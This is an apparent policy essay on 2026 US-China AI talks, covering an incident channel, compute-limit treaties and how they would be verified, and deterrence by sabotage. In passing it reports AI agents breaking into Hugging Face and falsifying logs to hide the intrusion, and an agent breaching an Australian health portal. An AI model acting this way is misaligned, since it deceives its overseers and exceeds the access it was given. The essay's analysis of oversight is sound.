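After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

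These are very different promises. A drone that picks its own target mid-battle would break the first, but it could comply with the second if an officer had ordered the attack that morning. Neither version defines involvement. It might require an officer to understand and judge a plan, or only to press a button when a machine recommends one. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

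The understanding appears in no written statement from the summit. The leaders were able to put a principle about weapons in writing, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a declaration in Shenzhen on the same day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In China's account of the meeting, Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026), but the reported remarks don't specifically mention military use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the idea would work in practice.

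The Lima statement covered much less than the Shenzhen understanding, but both governments published it, so either side's diplomats can quote it to the other. The Shenzhen understanding would be more useful if they wrote down even the weaker of Bessent's versions of it.

### What the incident channel would have to do

The incident channel is harder to make work than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some American commentators have compared it, the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A missile launch is unmistakable and the government that orders one knows about it, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a private company that has not noticed it.

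OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and tried to hide the attack by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If they had attacked a Chinese platform for sharing models instead, the two governments would have needed a way to communicate about it, which is the apparent purpose of the planned channel.

OpenAI would first have to discover the attack, despite the false logs, and then tell the US government. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before a channel between them could work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the reports go to a state office, and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, so the break-in would probably not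 have qualified on that ground.

An Australian case shows how slow voluntary reporting can be. An OpenAI agent breached a government health-data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is a close American ally, so a Chinese ministry could hardly expect faster notice without a rule requiring it.

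Washington would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report. Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a report is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would plainly cover the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a break-in at a model-sharing site might never be reported.

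A low threshold for reporting would mean that Washington admits to many small failures and Beijing has to sort through them, but a high one would leave out the early cases, when a warning is most useful. One compromise would be to report every confirmed break-in to technical staff and reserve calls between senior officials for cases of real harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

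The message could be short. Chinese engineers would need to know which machines the attack was coming from, when it began, whether the agents were still running, and what they had copied or changed. They would not need the model's weights or an account of how OpenAI trained it. Sharing the flaw that the agents used to get in is more difficult. If American systems have the same flaw, describing it would help Chinese hackers attack them, but withholding it would leave the victim open to another attack. The two sides could agree to delay that part until the software's maker has issued a fix.

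Someone also has to receive and understand the message. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. The September fact sheet did not name an agency on either side.

The hardest problem is belief. From inside the Chinese platform, an accident at an American company looks much like an operation by American intelligence. Suppose that Chinese officials think the two equally likely. They expect Washington to report 80% of real accidents within a day, and also to pass off 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a report arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 80%:

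(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a day passes without one, the probability falls to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a danger of announcing a channel before it works. Once Beijing expects to hear about accidents, it will take silence as a sign of guilt, even if Washington is silent only because the company has told it nothing. The channel therefore needs domestic reporting rules to be safe, and those rules should come first.

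Beijing might even learn of such an attack before Washington does, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious security incidents to the authorities within hours. The channel should therefore let the victim's government ask questions and get a quick answer, even if that answer is "we don't know yet".

An AI channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two ministries had had a direct phone line for years. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful during tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they share through it. Engineers who exchange routine reports every month could probably keep talking more easily than ministers who speak only in a crisis.

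### What can rivals safely share?

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could help China build more capable AI as well as safer AI. That risk depends on which knowledge is shared. The standard example of something safe to share is the permissive action link, a Cold War lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear warhead without making it more powerful.

Filtering a model's training data comes close to this. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the data before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and did about as well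 as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it in a prompt.

A method like this would be especially valuable in China, whose leading developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never had. The method would also protect Americans, and American officials lose almost nothing if a Chinese company adopts it.

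Other safety work is harder to separate from capability. A technique that keeps an agent following its instructions through a week-long task reduces the risk of accidents, but it also makes a better product and possibly a better military planner. Tests are an intermediate case. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen lists the steps that matter, and a developer who has the questions can train a model to pass. The two governments could avoid much of these problems by sharing how they design and score tests while keeping the questions secret.

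*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint work in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation. One country cannot usefully develop either alone, since a check is worthless if the other side does not trust it.

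Much safety research is already public, so an official exchange adds most on what companies keep private, especially incidents and tests of unreleased models. The American and British institutes could test Kimi K3 within a week of its release because Moonshot had published the weights. Chinese institutes have no comparable access to the best American models, which stay on the companies' own computers. If the dialogue covers testing before release, China would therefore learn more than the United States, which may make American officials reluctant. In return, they could ask Chinese companies to share test results before publishing weights, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

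Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, proposes in Caixin that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This seems sensible because both governments already ask something of developers at that stage, China through registration and the United States through September's voluntary accord, and could therefore compare existing procedures.

### Scientists' talks and Chinese safety work

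Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have met other Western and Chinese researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Yao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and his presence gives the meetings standing in China.

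At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take steps to gain undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

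Officials could use the red lines as a draft of what an incident channel might cover. The Hugging Face break-in came close to the red line on cyberattacks, and the false logs are at least a case of deception. But the scientists do not represent governments, and principles are easier to sign when the signers do not have to enforce them. Two years after the scientists proposed that AI systems should not improve themselves without approval, AI was writing much of the code at the leading American companies.

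As Chinese research on advanced AI safety has grown, new institutions have emerged. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments. The China AI Safety and Development Association was set up in February 2025 as a network of existing institutes, and serves as China's counterpart to the American and British testing bodies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions. The laboratory then tested recent models and found that some had reached a yellow line but none had reached a red one.

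The products' safety is less impressive. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has an interest in finding faults with Chinese models, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, gave DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba grades in the D range for their safety practices, and the best American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, only a C+. Both assessments are about a year old, and Chinese developers have released several generations of models since.

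China therefore has researchers who could take part in a serious technical exchange, and companies that need what it would provide. But the researchers may not be included. Economic officials lead the dialogue on both sides, and only the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting, which produced very little.

### Sceptics and supporters of the 2026 talks

Few experts claim that the 2026 summits made AI much safer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Chris McGuire, the former official who worked on the chip controls, said that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United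 States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any agreement.

Supporters' hopes are modest too. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington, but valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones, and McGuire himself accepts that dialogue can build some confidence.

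They disagree mainly about whether small steps lead to larger ones. The record from 2024 supports the sceptics, since the one meeting was not followed by a second and the Lima statement led to nothing broader. The 2026 talks have a better chance because both governments now have a practical problem to discuss. In 2024 runaway agents were a prediction, and officials could treat the subject as a pretext. Since then agents have broken into real systems, and in September OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings.

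American statements are still inconsistent. Trump told Fox News in Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but in a speech there the same week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In Washington on 20 November, he said the two countries could set up safeguards together and added that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent, who runs the dialogue, said the same day that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want shared management of the risks while it kept its technological advantage. He is probably right, but the two countries could still exchange warnings, since that would not change the American lead.

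The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump assured Xi relations would stay smooth while they both led their countries. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, suggested that Trump has less room to deliver on promises now that the Democrats have won Congress. A channel that relies on the leaders' rapport may be less likely to survive a change of president than one with its own staff and written procedures.

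For observers whose main fear is loss of control, the talks so far deal with a side issue. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A channel for incidents would not help much at that point. It could help earlier, by giving each government evidence of how the other's systems fail and some practice in trusting the other's reports. alesziegler, the Effective Altruism Forum user who wants a pause, thinks the two countries lack trust more than leverage. If that is right, even routine exchanges between engineers would be progress.

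The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A list of reportable incidents and the names of two offices on permanent duty would fit on one page and would not require either country to give up any chips or models. If the governments cannot produce that page in the next few months, even McGuire's low estimate of what they can agree on will look too high.

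## Could the two countries limit superintelligence, and how would a limit be enforced?

The United States and China could probably enforce a limit on training the largest AI models, because training them still takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Ruling out small hidden sites would be much harder, and better algorithms make such sites more useful every year. The more immediate obstacle is that neither government has shown any wish for a limit.

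### A draft treaty to halt training

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

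The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Other countries would join the treaty under this council, and a technical body would run the monitoring. The main limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
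| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

These limits are strict by current standards. Moonshot used about four times the upper limit to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. Even the November rule on chip rental lets Chinese customers rent enough H100s from a data centre to reach twice the limit in ninety days.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would have access to them. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track their output, and sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty would be denied by default.

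The draft also restricts research on making general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over many small sites, and improving AI chips and their manufacture. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to monitor a large share of the relevant people. Each country would punish its own offenders. A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually action by the others to disrupt its AI project.

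Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave their reason for such a drastic measure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so nobody can win the race, a conclusion Tegmark shares. But they don't want the US to stop alone. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, they ask for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none would fall behind by halting. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

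Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power to guard against far smaller risks. This argument is persuasive only if the treaty would remove most of the danger without creating comparable ones. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. But they argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence.

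The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could do much to help create superintelligence. That assumption has become less plausible, since Dario Amodei wrote five months later that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on new systems. A treaty signed today would therefore have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring use much harder.

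### Checking compliance, from the factory to the hidden site

Inspectors would start by counting new chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few plants to watch, inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. They would need the same access to SMIC in China. As a last resort, governments could halt production at any plant that refused inspection.

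Locating the chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, but governments could require owners to register their chips and check the registrations against sales records. This would work least well for chips smuggled into China, because the smugglers falsified the records.

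Inspectors at a declared data centre have to distinguish forbidden training from the ordinary running of a model. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between them. They could also install cameras, measure the flow of power and data, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests looking for implausible declarations, such as a major AI company claiming to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the power cut off. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode for the Effective Altruism Forum, put the cost of the monitoring hardware at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

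None of this would find an undeclared data centre. The table below shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find sites of different sizes, and how much power the chips at each site would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and the figures in the other rows are scaled down from that. The last column shows how quickly each site could reach the treaty's upper limit if its chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed.

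| H100s at the site | Power | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | Becoming difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | 21 kilowatts | Challenging | 2 years |

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers counted only about 500 data centres of that size worldwide in 2023, so analysts could examine each one. But a site with 10,000 H100s, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find, could match Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about 75 days. A country could also power a hidden site from a small reactor like those on warships, which would leave no trace on the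 public grid.

Governments would therefore depend heavily on informers. A data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment, and the MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers among them. But small sites need fewer of these people, so fewer could report a violation.

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would be 300,000, or thirty sites of 10,000 each. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group still thinks a hidden project with so little compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is the group's own estimate, and a hidden project that stole a more advanced model would need less time.

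### Why a fixed threshold wears out

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for six years, a result that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 14 (10,000/3⁶), which is fewer than the treaty would let anyone own without inspection. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

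Better chips make a site easier to hide because they do the same work with less electricity. Developers are also learning to spread training over several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require fewer chips, governments' ability to find hidden sites will fail before the other parts of the system do.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but within a decade or so they might be inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues think such inspections would be wrong even if they were possible, so they propose restricting the research instead, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. Their closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes data on nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces them, even in private. American courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional.

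A better algorithm can be developed without a factory and sent by email, so some forbidden research would surely continue. The ban could still help by slowing progress. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would take about sixteen years instead of six for the number of chips needed to fall from 10,000 to 16.

### A ceiling that rises

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a different treaty in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. Companies keep training better models, but only in data centres that both countries monitor and only up to a ceiling that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep these systems confined, and use them to work out how to align a superintelligence.

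Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, defends the rising ceiling by arguing that treaties don't last. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after a decade, the countries would resume the race with only the alignment progress people had made without help from more capable AI.

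MIRI's researchers reply that AI systems good enough to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to use. They also doubt that anyone could be sure of getting honest work from such systems. Alexander's argument depends on confining the systems, which he accepts would fail against a true superintelligence. The plan's creators don't consider it safe either. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The group gives something like the plan only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

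Whichever treaty the two countries chose, someone would have to decide when to relax the limits. Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball asked supporters of a pause what measure would have to be met first and who would judge it. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would decide by consensus, so either government could keep the limits in place by saying no, and the country that was behind would have a reason to do so.

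### What China could do during a halt

In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post on safety rules, Alexander notes that a halt to AI training would affect the two countries unequally. The United States is mostly building AI, while China is still mostly learning to make the chips. If a treaty stopped both from training larger models, China could keep improving its chip industry and be in a better position when the treaty ended. He suggests making the terms fair by waiting five to ten years until China has caught up on chips, restricting its chip development too, or compensating the United States in some other way.

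Waiting would defeat the purpose for anyone who expects superintelligence sooner. Compensation might be possible, but it is hard to think of any that the US government would accept for giving up its lead in a technology that officials regard as decisive.

MIRI's draft takes the remaining course, though mainly to keep verification possible. It restricts research into better chips and chipmaking methods, requires both countries to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, and lets them cap annual production. The same rules apply to everyone, but China's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and the treaty would freeze that gap. alesziegler expects China to accept only an equal ceiling, and Beijing might not consider a formally equal ceiling fair if American companies held seven times as much compute to fall back on should the treaty fail.

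The United States would lose little of its lead in chips during a two-year halt, but it could lose all of it during a ten-year halt without limits on chipmaking. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and then probably to overtake the United States, thanks to its manufacturing and energy supply.

*AI 2040* would require more of the United States, because each country could see much of what went on in the other's data centres and Chinese companies would have time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that whatever makes the plan attractive to China would make it unacceptable in Washington. He adds that a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Chip controls have already raised the same problem in bargaining over a deal. Better inspection cannot solve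 it, because a perfectly verifiable treaty can still leave one side worse off.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises an April 2026 article in which Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty, which has 191 members, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the rest renounce them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version could work similarly if the United States and China wanted to keep dangerous models from everyone else. American and Soviet arms control is a better comparison for a halt that binds the two countries themselves. The START treaty of 1991, for example, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

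Countries that distrust each other can still accept intrusive inspections, as they have for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits the agency's inspectors under a separate arrangement, and could perhaps admit AI inspectors to TSMC's plants in the same way. A treaty can also start with what is easiest to check. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly begin with the largest data centres, although a slow start would give cheats time to hide chips.

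The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in two ways. First, the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls threefold every year, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Second, the nuclear treaty has lasted despite several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, a treaty limiting it could not fail even once.

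### Threatening sabotage instead

Deterrence could enforce a limit without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept the rival's domination. It might begin with a covert cyberattack on a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. If each government expects the other to do this, neither should dare to bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and says it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Its strategy combines this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to compete economically and militarily.

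The idea has some appeal because it relies on the fear governments already have of each other and requires neither side to admit foreign inspectors. But a government stands to lose much less from sabotage than from nuclear retaliation. Suppose it gains *G* if its bid for superintelligence succeeds and loses *L* if a rival sabotages the bid, which happens with probability *q*. The government holds back only if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, which means that *q* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is ten times *L*, sabotage has to succeed about 91% of the time to deter the government. A government that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance might think the ratio was far higher, and would then go ahead unless it also feared a wider war.

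Reliable sabotage requires good intelligence. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithm is running in it, and a sudden improvement in methods could make an ordinary project decisive without any new construction. A false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed threat, because the government might attack a project that threatened nobody.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack, because AI improves month by month, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. If Beijing set the threshold at AI that speeds up AI research, American companies would already have crossed it. If it chose a certain amount of compute, better algorithms would soon make the threshold meaningless. A threshold also has to be public to deter anyone, but announcing it would encourage a rival to stop just short of it.

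A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but the victim might not know whether the intruder planned to go further. If the developer has kept copies of the model elsewhere, sabotage only delays the project, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. Katzke and Futerman treat this danger of attack as a reason not to race.

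Still, governments may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the MIRI draft treaty ultimately relies on sabotage too. It would require chips to be kept in known places, partly to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty. The draft's advantage is that both sides would have agreed on the red lines in advance, and inspectors could investigate a suspicion before anyone acted on it.

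### The proposals of late 2026

Some AI companies now want limits too. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. A lead is supposed to allow this kind of caution, but they say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage,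 which is why they want shared rules.

OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, one records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Models with lower perplexity are generally more capable.

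A perplexity limit avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the compute stays the same. But inspectors can't measure perplexity by satellite. They would need access to the model and a test text that the developer had never seen, so a treaty would still need chip counts so that inspectors know where to look.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at its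 perplexity limit could keep building more capable agents. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, and an agreement between rivals who both had reasons to cheat would have to rely heavily on them.

The most sweeping proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. An American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so the act alone would produce the one-sided pause that Yudkowsky and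 Soares reject.

Neither government is close to any of this. Trump opposes what he calls globalist regulation, House Speaker Mike Johnson has ruled out a moratorium, and Xi has not offered to slow down. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. The autumn summits set no limit on what either country may build.

Governments could prepare for a limit without agreeing to one. IFP recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and develop its own means of monitoring compute abroad, while tightening chip controls to extend its lead. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and Scher and colleagues expect chips that can resist tampering by a hostile state to take two to five years. If an accident persuaded the United States and China to accept a limit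 in 2028, development would need to have begun by about now for inspectors to have the equipment.

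## How far can the observers' own judgement be trusted?

Readers should judge the observers mainly by their arguments, because nobody knows how many of them hold each view. No published poll appears to show what rationalists or effective altruists think of the chip controls. The observers' predictions about Beijing have a mixed record, few of their best-known writers are specialists on China, and many of the think tanks they cite share a funder.

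### Nobody has polled them on chips

Surveys of these communities have covered related questions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. That group could include people who want the United States to stop alone and people who would stop only if China did too.

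In a small online poll of effective altruists, 39 people placed themselves on a 21-step scale from speeding up superintelligence everywhere to never building human-level AI. About 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause after some trigger, such as a disaster, and 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. The scale separated a worldwide pause from a pause by one country, the distinction that matters most for China, but the published summary combines the two.

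The people who lead the field see China as important. Before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, organisers asked attendees which of 14 kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Relations between China and the United States ranked in the top four, and technical safety research ranked tenth. But the result doesn't show which policy they prefer, because supporters of tighter chip controls and supporters of a treaty could both vote for more work on China. Only 59 people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, and one critic guessed that the guest list covered perhaps 30% of serious thinking about such risks.

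Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* might come closer to an answer. In October and November 2022, just as the first chip controls arrived, its researchers asked 229 specialists how they would feel about funding for each of 53 policy goals, and 107 replied. However, Rethink Priorities gives out the summary of results only on request, and the answers are four years old. The much larger Effective Altruism Survey of 2024, with about 1,850 respondents, looked at which causes people put first, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

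The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. It is not known whether effective altruists are more likely to support them than these voters are.

The wish for a way to slow down is easier to document, and it extends well beyond these communities. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the signatories partly concede his point, since they admit that no company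 or country will slow down alone. In a September survey of national security experts, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

None of this shows how the observers divide over chip controls. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep the controls and alesziegler wants to ease them, but all three are prominent because they write well and often, and their views are a poor guide to what their thousands of readers think.

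### Who pays for the research

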